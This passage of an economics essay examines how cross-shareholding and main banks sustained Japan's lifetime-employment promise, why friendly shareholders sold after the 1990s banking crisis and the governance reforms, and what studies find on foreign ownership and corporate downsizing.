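Researchers have found it hard to measure how much firms gained from the promise. Moriguchi cites a 1997 study of American steel producers by Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, who found that productivity rose substantially when firms adopted seven practices together, including a pledge not to lay workers off. Adopting one practice alone had no significant effect. Job security may therefore raise productivity only when combined with training and teamwork, and the study does not show how much of the gain came from the pledge itself.

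The promise also helped with recruitment. According to Country Studies' *Workplace*, by the 1960s the children of Japan's new middle class were aiming for jobs at prestigious large firms. Employers built close relationships with particular schools, which expected them to hire a steady number of graduates each year. Some firms cut hiring during the oil crisis of the 1970s, but Ahmadjian and Robinson report that they soon abandoned the cuts because they cost more than expected.

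### How firms kept the cost bearable

Firms could reduce labor costs without dismissing regular employees by cutting bonuses and overtime, hiring fewer graduates, or letting non-regular workers go. They could also offer older staff extra money to leave before the retirement age of 55.

A firm with 900 regular employees and 100 temporary workers, all working 10% overtime, uses as much labor as 1,100 people on normal hours. Ending overtime reduces this to 1,000, and dismissing the temporary workers reduces it to 900. The firm can therefore cut its labor by 18% without dismissing any regular employees.

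Until the late 1920s, firms usually promoted temporary workers to regular status after a short period of satisfactory work. Large employers then began to keep them on renewable contracts indefinitely, paying them less than regular workers for similar tasks. Employers could dismiss these workers without notice or a retirement allowance, and openly described them as a necessary buffer that protected their "mainstay employees" from swings in business.

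Firms could also send regular employees to work at an affiliated company, a practice called *shukko*. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, entire industries shut down, and troubled firms transferred workers to affiliates that were doing better. The state guided much of this process, and strong business groups and main banks supported it. Ahmadjian and Robinson say people did not see these cuts as a retreat from lifetime employment. The promise therefore guaranteed a job somewhere in the group more than a particular job, and it was easier to keep while healthy affiliates could take people in.

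### Who had the promise

Large firms promised lifetime jobs to male factory workers as well as male managers, largely because the postwar unions had insisted on equal treatment for the two groups. During the years of rapid growth, similar practices spread to some smaller firms and beyond manufacturing, but most Japanese workers never had such a promise.

The system also left out most women. Full membership of a large firm required long hours and complete dedication, which assumed that someone else was looking after the home and children. Moriguchi argues that the system therefore reinforced the division between male breadwinners and housewives. It also widened the pay gap between large and small firms. Large firms did most of their hiring when young men left school, so a man who missed his chance then might never get another.

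### A sacrifice or a paying strategy?

The American Prospect (1992) describes skeptics who considered lifetime employment a myth and held that Japanese businesses reacted to prices just as American ones did. The low coverage gives this view some support, but the data on tenure do not. Kambayashi and Kato cite Hashimoto and Raisian's finding that between 1977 and 1982 Japanese workers were much more likely than Americans to stay with the same employer. The difference between Japan and Western Europe was smaller.

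Moriguchi argues that the promise was good business. Large firms offered it when labor shortages and strikes made it expensive not to. They offered it mainly to workers whose skills and cooperation they needed, and withheld it from those who were easier to replace. Moriguchi adds that the system did not suit every Japanese firm, only those where company-specific skills mattered.

In a recession, however, keeping surplus workers was a sacrifice, because dismissing them would have saved money immediately. Many large firms tried to dismiss workers in 1949. But workers had little reason to train and cooperate in good years unless they believed that the firm would keep them in bad ones. On this evidence, the promise was mainly a profitable strategy, and losses in recessions were part of its cost. Temporary workers also bore some of the burden, because they lost their jobs first.

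## How did cross-shareholding and keiretsu protect the promise, and why did that protection weaken?

A firm that keeps surplus workers through a recession is an attractive target for the kind of takeover Shleifer and Summers described, in which the buyer profits by breaking promises to employees. Large Japanese firms prevented such takeovers by placing most of their shares with stable shareholders, mainly banks, insurers and trading partners.

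### How managers chose their shareholders

Before the Second World War, a few families controlled much of Japanese industry through conglomerates called zaibatsu. The occupation authorities broke these up and scattered their shares among individual investors. The new managers had no powerful owner above them, but anyone who bought enough shares could remove them. Firms from the same former zaibatsu then pressed one another to buy their stock. Miyajima and Kuroki quote a saying about this period that managers chose friendly shareholders instead of shareholders choosing managers.

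*Does Regulation Matter?* (Jidinger and Miyajima, 2020) shows that the government encouraged cross-shareholding by relaxing antitrust limits on companies owning each other's shares and urging insurers to buy. When the stock market collapsed in the mid-1960s, financial institutions with official backing set up two organizations to support prices, which bought about 5% of the shares of all listed companies. When the organizations began selling these shares in 1968, about half went to banks, insurers and other companies. Japan was then opening its stock market to foreigners, and managers feared foreign takeovers. A 1966 rule change had also let companies sell new shares at a discount to chosen partners without first offering them to existing shareholders. Miyajima and Kuroki calculate that long-term corporate and financial holders owned 23.6% of the stock in 1950, 47.4% in 1965 and a peak of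 62.2% in 1974.

The friendly shareholders also benefited. A bank with shares in a borrower strengthened its claim on the firm's loan business, and a supplier could protect its orders by holding shares in a customer. Firms that held shares in their banks earned good returns, because bank shares usually beat the market between 1965 and 1974.

### A hostile bid against 60% and 25%

Most friendly stakes were small. From 1987 the law allowed a bank to own no more than 5% of another company, down from 10%, so no bank could protect a firm alone.

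If twelve friendly shareholders each own 5% of a company with 100 million shares, they hold 60% together. A hostile bidder who offers ¥1,300 for shares trading at ¥1,000, and persuades every other shareholder to sell, gets 40 million shares. A majority requires just over 50 million, so the bidder must also win over at least three of the twelve, since two would bring it to exactly half. Anthropic's founders will hold a comparable majority on most matters through special voting rights, without depending on anyone's loyalty.

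If only five of those friendly shareholders remain, they hold 25% and the other 75 million shares are open to the bidder. The bidder wins if the owners of just over two thirds of those shares accept, even if all five friendly shareholders refuse to sell.

A 25% bloc still helps management when an investor tries to replace the directors, because many small shareholders don't vote. If the whole bloc backs management and 60% of the other shares vote, the challenger needs about 78% of those other votes to win. A challenger can't win against a 60% bloc that votes together for management.

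Each friend holds 5 million shares, so it gives up a gain of ¥1.5 billion by refusing the bid. Suppose the friend is a bank that earns ¥200 million a year from lending to the company. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, that business is worth ¥2 billion, so the bank refuses. But if the company starts to borrow from bond investors and the bank's income from it falls to ¥100 million a year, the business is worth only ¥1 billion and the bank would do better to sell.

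Selling also invited retaliation, since the company and its bank often owned each other's shares and either could sell in response. Miyajima and Kuroki found signs of this fear in the late 1990s. Companies with a low market value or fewer friendly shareholders were less likely to sell their bank shares, even though those shares had become a poor investment.

This protection let managers treat shareholders much like lenders. By the late 1960s, dividends at Japanese firms had almost stopped responding to profits. In good years the extra profit stayed in the company, where it could pay for growth or for surplus staff in the next recession.

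### What happened when a firm got into trouble

Friendly shareholders could keep a bidder out, but a firm relied on its main bank to help it pay workers it no longer needed. The bank's rescue could include sending in bankers to run the company. The former banker R. Taggart Murphy recalls that Sumitomo Bank regularly lent staff to the struggling brewer Asahi, and that two of Asahi's presidents came from the bank.

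Main banks also helped clients through their shareholdings. Using data from 1995 to 2002, Miyajima and Kuroki found that companies short of cash were especially likely to sell shares in their main bank, while the bank tended to keep its shares in them even when its own finances were weak. They argue that banks let clients raise money this way in a crisis, and that investors would have taken a sale by the bank as a sign that the client was in serious trouble.

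Isogai (2014), in *Transformation of the Japanese Corporate System*, gives two reasons why main banks lost their hold over clients. From the 1980s, financial deregulation eroded their lending profits, and in the 1990s, bad loans left them too weak to credibly threaten to shut down a client.

Other companies in the group could take in surplus staff, as they had after the oil shocks. After the electronics maker NEC announced a large restructuring in 1999, the parent company's workforce fell from 35,000 to 23,000 between 2000 and 2004, while the whole group's fell only from 150,000 to 148,000. Isogai takes this as a sign that large firms kept people employed by moving them to affiliates. But these are only totals, so some people may have left while group companies hired others.

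NEC could still do this when banks across Japan were selling their cross-held shares, because the 148,000 worked for NEC and companies it controlled. A parent's control of its subsidiaries does not depend on friendly shareholders, so those sales did not directly threaten this part of the system.

### Was the keiretsu a myth?

Economist Yoshiro Miwa and legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer reject much of this account. In *The Fable of the Keiretsu* (2002), they argue that the keiretsu "lacked economic substance from the start". They say Marxist scholars looking for domination by "monopoly capital" invented the groups, Western scholars eager for examples of culturally distinctive group behavior believed them, and later economists built the groups into their statistical work. Miwa and Ramseyer consider the shareholdings within the groups trivial, and in a later book of the same name they also treat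 main bank rescues as largely a legend.

In *A Skeptic's Guide to Miwa and Ramseyer's "The Fable of the Keiretsu"*, Puchniak (2007) uses Miwa and Ramseyer's own figures against them. Group companies other than banks and insurers had cross-shareholdings of 7.6% to 17.6%. That is a substantial stake in a large company whose other owners are widely scattered, though Miwa and Ramseyer think it is small. The 46 Mitsubishi companies had made 219 of the 2,070 possible investments in each other, almost five each. In 1975, between 40% and 86% of a group's companies, depending on the group, borrowed most from its main bank. Puchniak concludes that Miwa and Ramseyer have shown that other scholars exaggerated, but not that the groups did not exist.

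The evidence on rescues is weaker than the evidence on ownership. Murphy's recollection of Asahi supports Puchniak, but one rescue can't show how often banks stepped in. Banks did not save every failing client, and researchers who study well-known rescues will miss the closures that got little attention.

The objection does less damage to the explanation of lifetime employment, because a company could have friendly shareholders without belonging to a keiretsu. Miyajima and Kuroki studied 1,087 large listed companies as of March 1995 and found that 95% had cross-shareholdings with at least one bank. Companies had such ties with three banks on average. Even if the six big groups were a scholarly invention, a hostile bidder would still have faced these friendly shareholders. Miwa and Ramseyer also discuss lifetime employment in only one paragraph, which disputes the usual theory of why it exists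 but not the data on long tenure.

### Did friendly owners shelter bad managers?

Shareholders who never sell and never complain also protect managers who are doing a poor job. Miyajima and Kuroki compared companies listed in the top section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange between 1985 and 2002. Companies with more bank ownership had lower returns on assets and lower stock market valuations. Friendly shareholders other than banks had a much weaker effect. Companies in which another company held more than 15% of the shares did better than others, which suggests that large corporate owners monitored managers more closely.

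A bank that both owns shares in a company and lends to it has less reason to push for high profits, since it mainly wants the loan repaid and may be glad to lend more. But the link between bank ownership and weak performance could partly run the other way. Miyajima and Kuroki also found that banks kept their shares in weak clients and sold their shares in strong ones, which would make bank ownership look harmful even if it had no effect. They tried to account for this and still call the result tentative.

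Miyajima (2025), *日本企業の株式所有構造の進化*, a set of slides on how Japanese share ownership has evolved, summarizes research on the "quiet life", the idea that managers without outside pressure avoid difficult decisions. Cross-shareholding sheltered managers from that pressure. The research found that after 2000, firms with more cross-shareholding invested less in equipment, research and acquisitions, partly because expansion could force them to cut jobs later. They were also slower to sell subsidiaries and withdraw from weak businesses.

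This looks like bad management to a shareholder, but an employee in the weak business may see it as a kept promise. Friendly shareholders made both possible, so it is hard to credit them with protecting jobs without also blaming them for protecting inefficiency. Miyajima also cites a finding that companies with more stable shareholders did less on environmental and social issues. Friendly shareholders gave managers who wanted to keep a promise the freedom to do so.

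### How much of the protection is left

The Japanese stock exchanges publish a yearly survey of the ownership of listed companies, measured by market value. The latest figures, from the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Summary of 2025 Shareownership Survey* (2026), are for the end of March 2026. Survey years run to the following March, so the 1990 figures are for March 1991.

| Owner (% of market value) | 1990 | 2000 | 2005 | 2015 | 2025 |
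|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and regional banks | 15.7 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Life insurers | 12.0 | 8.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Non-life insurers | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Business corporations | 30.1 | 21.8 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 17.7 |
| Trust banks | 9.8 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 21.8 |
| Foreigners | 4.7 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 34.7 |
| Individuals | 20.4 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 17.5 | 17.4 |

The first four rows contain most of the traditional friendly shareholders. Their combined share fell from 61.7% to 22.6%, close to the 60% and 25% in the takeover example.

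These categories do not measure cross-shareholding, however. "Business corporations" includes parent companies that control listed subsidiaries, and firms that own shares in a partner that owns none of theirs. It also includes shares that companies have bought back, which have no votes and made up 4.4% of the whole market in March 2026. Insurers may own shares purely as an investment, and the foreign category has included industrial partners such as Renault, which owned a large stake in Nissan.

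Estimates of cross-shareholding depend heavily on the definition. Miyajima counts only confirmed cases in which two firms own each other's shares, and puts them at 9.6% of the market in 2004, 8.9% in 2014 and 6.2% in 2023. The broker Nomura uses a much broader definition in *Japan Cross-Shareholdings Enter a Dynamic New Era* (2024) and gets 30.8% for March 2024. Miyajima and Kuroki use two measures of stable shareholding, the narrower of which fell from about 45% in the early 1990s to 27.1% in 2002. All these measures fell, but their levels are not comparable with one another.

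The trust banks, which have grown, mostly hold shares on behalf of pension and investment funds, though their name suggests a friendly bank. Much of this money follows a stock index, so the fund can't sell a company it dislikes. According to Miyajima, the government pension fund and the central bank's index funds together own 10% to 12% of the market. These investors are about as patient as owners can be, but they haven't promised to side with management, and their fund managers vote at shareholders' meetings. This is a change from the period when Japan's patient owners were largely the same institutions that were friendly to management.

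### Why the friends sold

The ties were loosening before the crisis that broke them. In the 1980s, large, profitable companies began to borrow from bond investors and relied less on their banks. Japanese share prices fell sharply after 1989, and foreign funds that had considered the shares too expensive became steady buyers from 1991.

Bank shares began to do worse than the rest of the market in 1995, as small lenders failed. Hokkaido Takushoku Bank and the brokerage Yamaichi Securities collapsed in November 1997, and the Long-Term Credit Bank followed in October 1998. By February 1999 bank shares had lost almost half their value since March 1995, while the market as a whole had lost about 14%. The banking crisis had made bank shares a risky investment for companies that had held them out of loyalty, and in 1999 these companies reduced more than a fifth of their bank shareholdings.

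The banks sold too, because they needed cash to cover bad loans. Some banks and companies appear to have agreed to sell their shares in each other, since both sides often sold in the same year. In other cases the company sold first and the bank sold a year later. Miyajima and Kuroki interpret these later sales as retaliation, the threat of which had previously kept both sides from selling.

**Market-value accounting.** New accounting rules from around 1999 made companies report shareholdings at current prices instead of purchase prices, so a fall in a partner's share price showed up in the holder's own accounts. Banks faced a similar problem with international rules on how much capital they must keep. In 1999 their shareholdings were worth almost twice their core capital, so a 20% fall in share prices would have wiped out nearly 40% of that capital before tax and might have forced them to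 lend less.

In 2001 parliament passed a law that barred banks from owning shares worth more than their core capital. The major banks held one and a half times that amount and had to sell about ¥10 trillion of shares. The government set up a corporation to buy some of them, and the Bank of Japan bought others. In 2001 alone, banks reduced 40% of their shareholdings in companies.

From 1999 the banks mainly sold shares that were easy to trade and highly valued, and kept their shares in companies for which they were the main bank. Strong companies that could raise money elsewhere lost their friendly shareholders first, while many weaker ones kept theirs. Any later comparison between companies with new owners and companies with old ones has to allow for the differences that existed before the owners changed.

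Sales of cross-held shares slowed after the mid-2000s. Business corporations owned slightly more of the market in 2015 than in 2000, and reformers next targeted their shareholdings in each other. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, who returned to office in 2012, wanted companies to use their capital more productively. In 2014 a government-backed report by the governance scholar Kunio Ito called for a return on equity of 8%. A Stewardship Code for investors followed that year, and a Corporate Governance Code for listed companies in 2015. Both codes are "comply or explain", so those covered may ignore a principle if they say why.

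The 2015 code told companies to disclose their policy on shares held for business reasons and to assess whether holding them made sense. In *The Impact of Corporate Governance Reforms on Cross-shareholdings in Japan*, Miyajima and Saito (2023) consider the requirement to disclose a policy for reducing cross-shareholdings among the most distinctive parts of the Japanese reforms.

Jidinger and Miyajima tested whether such a soft rule could work. They randomly sampled 200 companies from the quarter of large listed firms with the most business shareholdings relative to their assets. These companies sold shares in an average of 2.5 partners before the reforms and 3.4 afterwards. The chance of a company selling a given holding rose from 6.6% in 2010–2013 to 14% in 2014–2017. Companies were less willing to sell when the partner also owned their shares, but this reluctance weakened after the reforms.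 Share prices were also rising in those years, which made selling more attractive, so the code may not explain the whole increase.

Companies that sold cross-shareholdings paid higher dividends, bought back more of their own shares and accumulated cash. The government had wanted them to invest the proceeds, but Jidinger and Miyajima found no evidence that they spent more on equipment, research or acquisitions.

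In 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked companies to pay attention to their cost of capital, the return investors could expect from similar investments elsewhere, and put particular pressure on companies whose market value was below the net assets in their accounts. Holding shares in business partners makes that problem worse by lowering a company's overall return. A company with ¥100 billion of shareholders' money might earn 10% on the ¥80 billion invested in its business and 2% in dividends on ¥20 billion of partners' shares, for an overall return of 8.4%. If it sells the shares and returns the money to its owners, the return rises to 10% without any improvement in the business.

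Global Finance's *Japan Megabanks' Sale Of Strategic Shares Marks Big Priority Shift* reports that Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency, suspected firms of relabeling business shareholdings to avoid the disclosure rules. The agency has since tightened those rules, according to its *Action Programme for Corporate Governance Reform 2025* (2025).

Insurers had kept large stakes in the companies they insured, which gave them an advantage in competing for those companies' business. A price-fixing scandal among non-life insurers in 2023 drew attention to these ties, and in September 2024 the industry's association told its members to cut their cross-shareholdings. The three largest groups planned to sell about ¥1.37 trillion of shares in the following financial year, Insurance Journal reported in May 2025.

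Activist investors buy a stake in a company and press its managers to change course. In the 2000s they mostly failed because ordinary fund managers didn't support them. Since about 2018 activists have often worked more quietly and found more allies, and Miyajima estimates that they now hold stakes of at least 5% in one in twenty listed companies.

The pressure has reached even Toyota, which has one of the strongest corporate groups in Japan. In 2024 two of the country's largest banks prepared to sell ¥1.32 trillion of Toyota shares, partly back to the company, according to The Japan Times. In early 2026 Toyota was planning for banks and insurers to sell about $19 billion more of its shares, according to a Reuters report on GDN Online. Toyota could no longer set its own terms even for a deal within its group. After critics called its bid for Toyota Industries, an affiliated company, unfair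 to small shareholders, the activist fund Elliott forced it to raise the offer in March.

Many companies now ask friendly shareholders to sell their stakes. Nintendo approached Kyoto Financial, a shareholder since the 1960s, about selling its stake, and paired the sale with a buyback. A buyback lets a friendly shareholder sell without the shares going to an unfamiliar investor. Companies can also keep the repurchased shares and later place them with a new ally, which Miyajima sees as a shift from cross-shareholding towards strategic alliances. The protection has therefore weakened but not disappeared, although hostile bidders have more opportunities than before. The Taiwanese company Yageo bought the sensor maker Shibaura Electronics after a bidding war, which Nomura (2026) connects to the changes in Japanese governance.

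### A protection the state helped to build and then to remove

Cross-shareholding declined because of a banking crisis and public policy as well as market forces. Miyajima and Kuroki found that bank ownership was associated with weaker company performance from the mid-1980s, yet it lasted another decade, and only the banking crisis overcame the inertia. Public policy then drove much of the remaining decline. The state had encouraged friendly shareholdings from the 1950s to the 1970s and tolerated them until the early 1990s. After 1997 it limited them by law, bought unwanted shares and made companies justify the holdings they kept. CLSA strategist Nicholas Smith told Reuters that Abe had started the change and that activists were "in the sidecar".

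Officials wanted safer banks and more productive companies, and there is little sign in the sources on these reforms that anyone set out to end lifetime employment. A promise that depends on a particular kind of owner can therefore lose its support because of decisions made for other reasons.

Business still has some influence over policy. A draft of the latest governance code told companies to keep checking whether they were putting their cash and deposits to good use. Companies objected that activists would exploit the wording, and the final text made cash one item in a longer list of financial and physical assets, according to Wu's *日本公司治理規範將改版* (2026), a Taiwanese press report. Yokota's *Does a Shorter Governance Code Reduce Directors' Responsibilities?* (2026) dates the revised code to July 2026. Wu's *日本企業治理邁入第二階段* (2026) reports that by October Ito was describing the base of stable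 shareholders as gradually falling apart. Ito's example was the sportswear maker Asics, which had announced it would cut its business shareholdings to zero.

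## What did Japanese firms do when their shareholders changed?

As friendly shareholders sold, foreign investors came to own much more of the Japanese stock market. Most were American and European institutions that had made no promise to side with management. If friendly shareholders had helped firms keep their promise to workers, firms with more foreign ownership should have cut more jobs. In the 1990s they did, although the difference was modest and appeared mainly after many other firms had started cutting. Studies that extend into the 2000s have conflicting findings on whether the difference lasted.

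### Pioneer's 35 managers

In January 1993 the electronics maker Pioneer told 35 managers to retire early or lose their jobs by the end of the month. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pioneer Tells 35 to Retire or Be Fired* (1993), they were all men over 50 who had expected to stay until 60. Pioneer picked them from 1,160 managers based on their productivity and offered them 12 to 24 months' pay. A spokesman acknowledged that they were what the Japanese call "folks by the window", older employees kept on the payroll but no longer considered useful. Pioneer's profits had fallen by 44% in a year, but it still made $88 million before tax in the six months to September 1992.

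The ultimatum affected 3% of the company's managers, and the press treated it as a sign that lifetime employment was ending. Ahmadjian and Robinson report that Pioneer withdrew it several weeks later, allegedly because of bad publicity and pressure from its union.

Pioneer had been blunter than most firms. In early 1993 the Japan Institute of Labour reported that 40% of firms had cut overtime, 7.4% had transferred staff to related companies and 7% were offering special early-retirement packages. Just under 1% had laid people off, dismissed them or actively sought volunteers to leave.

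By the end of the decade much larger cuts were going ahead. In 1999 NEC moved to eliminate 15,000 jobs and Sony 17,000, and an HSBC strategist called Sony the new "de facto standard" in the Los Angeles Times' *Sony to Cut 17,000 Jobs in Bold Restructuring*. Matsushita, which had championed lifetime employment since its foundation, held out until July 2001, when it announced staff cuts for the first time, according to the Japan Institute of Labour's *Large companies announce workforce reduction plans*. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks restructuring, recorded that Pioneer itself announced 10,000 job cuts worldwide in 2009, 6,000 of them permanent positions. Four years later, 716 employees of its Japanese companies took early retirement, more than the roughly 600 expected, according to Pioneer's *Results of Early Retirement Program* (2013).

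### Safety in numbers

Ahmadjian and Robinson think Pioneer's mistake was to cut jobs early, when almost no other firm was doing so and it drew all the criticism. Once hundreds of firms were cutting jobs, each could say that everyone else was doing it. Restructuring announcements in newspapers rose from 505 in 1990 to 5,324 in 1994, so any single one was less likely to stand out.

To test the idea, they followed 1,638 listed companies in 18 industries from 1990 to 1997. They counted a firm as downsizing if its workforce shrank by 5% or more in a year, whatever method it used. They used headcounts rather than press announcements because Japanese firms often announced large reductions without saying what they had carried out.

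| Share of firms cutting staff in the year (%) | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 5% or more | 5.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| By 10% or more | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

By 1997 more than half of the firms had cut their workforce by at least 5% in some year, and more than a fifth had cut it by at least 10%. The main triggers were poor profits and falling sales. But large firms and old firms held back even when their results were bad, as did firms that paid more than their industry's average and firms that graduates had ranked among the most attractive employers in the 1980s.

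Their reluctance faded as other firms cut jobs. For each year, Ahmadjian and Robinson measured how common downsizing had been among the other companies over the previous three years. The rate ranged from 5.7% to 19.4%. Their estimates imply that a firm's size discouraged downsizing only half as strongly at the top of that range as at the bottom, and not at all if the firm had also had two poor years. The pattern was similar for old, prestigious and high-wage firms. In the terms of Granovetter's threshold model, these firms had higher thresholds than small, young and less admired firms.

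In the United States, by contrast, Art Budros found that larger firms were more likely to downsize, apparently because shareholders were watching them and expected it. Being well known made firms more careful to do what the people watching them approved of, which in Japan in the early 1990s was keeping workers on.

Other explanations could produce the same figures. Large firms have more money and can bear losses for longer, so they would cut later even if they didn't care about criticism. Ahmadjian and Robinson accounted for the number of poor years each firm had been through, and the effect of other firms' cuts remained. Growing pessimism about the economy doesn't fit well either, because business confidence was at its lowest in 1994 and downsizing kept rising as growth returned. If job cuts had simply become fashionable, firms with good results would have started making them too, but cuts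 stayed closely tied to weak profits and sales.

Competition is harder to rule out. A firm whose rivals have cut their wage bills may have to do the same to match their prices, whether or not it fears criticism, so less-restrained competitors could also make cuts spread. Competition seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ahmadjian and Robinson measured cuts across all the listed firms in their sample, most of which did not compete with one another, and controlled for each firm's profits and sales growth. But they found large differences between industries and thought that firms might also have been copying others in their own industry, a question they left for later research.

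The safety-in-numbers effect mostly disappears for cuts of 10% or more, except at firms with a strong reputation among graduates. Ahmadjian and Robinson suggest that such large cuts were still rare enough to attract attention whatever other firms were doing. Firms in enough trouble to cut a tenth of their staff in a year may also have had no time to wait for others to cut first.

### What a 5% fall means

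A firm's headcount can fall without the firm breaking its promise of lifetime employment. Suppose a company's staff are spread evenly over 40-year careers, so that 2.5% retire each year, and another 2.5% leave by choice. If the company hires nobody for a year, its headcount drops by 5% without any dismissals, and it counts as downsizing.

Most large manufacturers avoided layoffs during the recession. In a 1993 government survey of manufacturers with more than 1,000 employees, 70% had adjusted their workforce but only 2% had laid off staff or suggested voluntary retirement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The End of Japanese-Style Human Resource Management*. A year later, 56% of similar companies planned to keep lifetime employment, and only 5.8% thought it needed fundamental revision.

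Ahmadjian and Robinson argue that a hiring freeze is still a breach, because the system depended on new recruits joining each year, and a missing year leaves a permanent gap in the ranks. A freeze does mean that fewer young people receive the promise. But it also protects the people who already have it, and firms used it for that reason.

Headcounts can also mislead in the other direction. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japanese take a hint* describes a young manager at a drug company in 1999 whose bosses praised his work but demoted him. He said they would keep up the pressure until he quit. Official statistics count someone who resigns under such pressure as having left voluntarily. Those statistics did show a limited change. At firms with more than 1,000 employees, the share of departures that the Ministry of Labor attributed to management reasons rose from 2.3% in 1980 to 9.3% in 1998.

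### How much did foreign owners matter?

Ahmadjian and Robinson also found that firms with higher foreign ownership were more likely to downsize. They measured foreign ownership in the year before the downsizing. The effect was small. Their estimates imply that a firm with a 14% chance of downsizing in a given year would have had about a 16% chance if foreigners had owned another 20 percentage points of its shares. A drop of about 1.3 percentage points in its return on assets would have made the same difference. Few firms had close to 20 extra points, as the average foreign stake over the period was 4.1%.

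Foreign ownership made almost no difference while downsizing was rare. Once downsizing was as common as in the later years, the same 20-point increase in foreign ownership would have raised a 22% chance of downsizing to about 29%. Ahmadjian and Robinson infer that firms with many foreign owners also preferred to wait for other firms to downsize first. Both estimates are uncertain because each is a little under twice its standard error, just short of statistical significance on the usual two-sided test. The evidence that large firms waited for others is much stronger than the evidence that foreign shareholders pushed them to downsize.

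Ahmadjian and Robbins (2005) studied 1,626 Japanese firms in the 1990s and found that foreign ownership increased both downsizing and asset sales. The effect was weaker in firms where Japanese financial institutions and other companies held more of the shares, which fits the idea that protection came from the mix of shareholders as a whole.

Foreign investors rarely demanded job cuts openly. Ahmadjian and Robbins attribute these investors' influence to the firms' dependence on their capital. As the banks weakened, firms needed other buyers for their shares, so managers had reason to care what those buyers wanted. Managers could easily learn this from American investment banks, whose published reports regularly praised Japanese companies that announced plans to shrink their workforce. Foreign shareholders also traded more often than Japanese ones, so their opinions could affect the share price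 quickly. Investors can therefore weaken a promise without asking anyone to break it, which matters to any firm that must keep raising money, including AI developers.

Causation could also run the other way, with foreign funds seeking out and buying shares in companies that were already planning to restructure. Measuring ownership a year earlier doesn't remove this problem, since a fund can anticipate the next year's cuts. Ahmadjian and Robbins tested for reverse causation and still concluded that foreign ownership led to restructuring.

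### When the friendly owner was a bank

They also found that firms in which banks owned more shares made more of the very large cuts, which does not fit a simple story of kind Japanese owners and harsh foreign ones.

Banks had not always had this effect. Iwatsubo (2003), in *On the Bank-led Rescues of Financially Distressed Firms in Japan*, studied companies that ran into financial trouble before the deregulation of the 1980s. Those with a main bank cut their operating expenses significantly less than those without close bank ties, and their performance improved less. Iwatsubo thinks managers avoided sharp cuts because they expected the bank to support them.

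*Determinants of the Timing of Downsizing Among Large Japanese Firms* (Noda, 2013) offers a way to reconcile the two findings. Before 1997, main banks tended to let a client keep its staff until it had made losses for two years in a row, and then pressed it to downsize. This pattern would produce few small staff cuts and some very large ones, so employees would be safer in a mild recession but more exposed in a deep one.

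Banks tended to keep shares in their weaker clients, which may also explain part of the result. By the late 1990s, firms with high bank ownership were more likely to be in serious trouble, and troubled firms make large cuts whoever owns them.

### Studies that reach into the 2000s

Fukuda, of Kyoto University, reached a different conclusion in *Labor Reduction and Foreign Shareholders in Japan Since the Late 1990s*. The study covers 1,837 listed non-financial firms from fiscal 1997 to 2007, when foreign ownership grew quickly and most industries shed staff. Fukuda compared the yearly change in each firm's workforce with earlier changes in its foreign ownership, controlling for sales, profits, wages, debt and size.

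Firms whose foreign ownership rose had slightly higher employment growth afterwards. The estimate is statistically significant but tiny. An increase of half a percentage point in the foreign share, about the average for a year, went with a rise of 0.01 percentage points in employment growth. Over the same period, the average firm's workforce shrank by 0.38% a year. Fukuda concludes that the job losses had nothing to do with foreign shareholders and came from falling profits and the replacement of regular employees with non-regular workers.

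Across industries, too, larger rises in foreign ownership did not always come with larger falls in employment. Between 1997 and 2007, foreign ownership of makers of transport equipment, which includes cars, rose from 13.1% to 37.8%, and their workforce fell by 9.8%. In land transport, foreign ownership rose from 5.9% to 17.0%, but the workforce fell by 59.7%. Foreign investors may have preferred industries that were doing well and had little need to cut jobs.

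In *The Lost Decade and Employment Adjustment Behavior of Japan's Firms*, Noda and Hirano reach a conclusion between the two sides. They studied the use of voluntary and early retirement from 1991 to 2003, and divided the period at 1997, the year of the banking collapses. Before then, neither foreign nor stable shareholders made a significant difference. From 1997, firms with more stable shareholders were less likely to use these programs. Foreign shareholders made cuts more likely, but only when profits fell.

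| Study | Firms and period | What counts as a cut | Effect of foreign owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadjian and Robinson | 1,638 listed firms, 1990–1997 | Headcount down by at least 5% in a year | More cuts, mainly once others were cutting |
| Ahmadjian and Robbins | 1,626 firms, 1990s | Downsizing and asset sales | More of both, less so with strong domestic owners |
| Noda and Hirano | Firms that had adjusted jobs or pay, 1991–2003 | Voluntary or early retirement | None before 1997, then more cuts when profits fell |
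| Fukuda | 1,837 listed firms, fiscal 1997–2007 | Yearly change in headcount | Very slightly more staff |

The difference in periods does not explain the disagreement well. Foreign owners held far more shares in Fukuda's period than in the early 1990s, so their influence should have been easier to see.

The difference in what the researchers measured may explain more. For example, two groups might each contain 100 firms with 1,000 employees apiece. In the group with few foreign owners, 10 firms cut 60 jobs each and the rest stay the same size. In the group with many foreign owners, 20 firms cut 60 jobs each, but 60 others hire 10 people each. Both groups lose 600 jobs overall. A study of average headcount would correctly find no effect of foreign ownership, while a study that counted cuts of 5% or more would correctly find that it had doubled the number of firms making them. Noda and Hirano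 found that foreign owners mattered only when profits fell, which is the kind of effect that an average would hide.

Noda and Hirano also looked only at firms that had already adjusted their workforce or wages. If foreign shareholders influenced whether a firm made any adjustment, and not which method it chose, this sample would miss much of their effect. This could be why Noda and Hirano found no effect before 1997, a period in which Ahmadjian and Robinson found a small one.

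In a later paper, Noda concludes that weaker main banks and more influential foreign owners changed the timing of downsizing after 1997, and that the overall changes in employment practices were "slight but non-negligible". That description fits most of these results. Fukuda's data end in March 2008 and Noda and Hirano's in March 2003, so neither study covers the governance reforms of the 2010s or the further rise in foreign ownership since.

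### Keeping the core and satisfying investors

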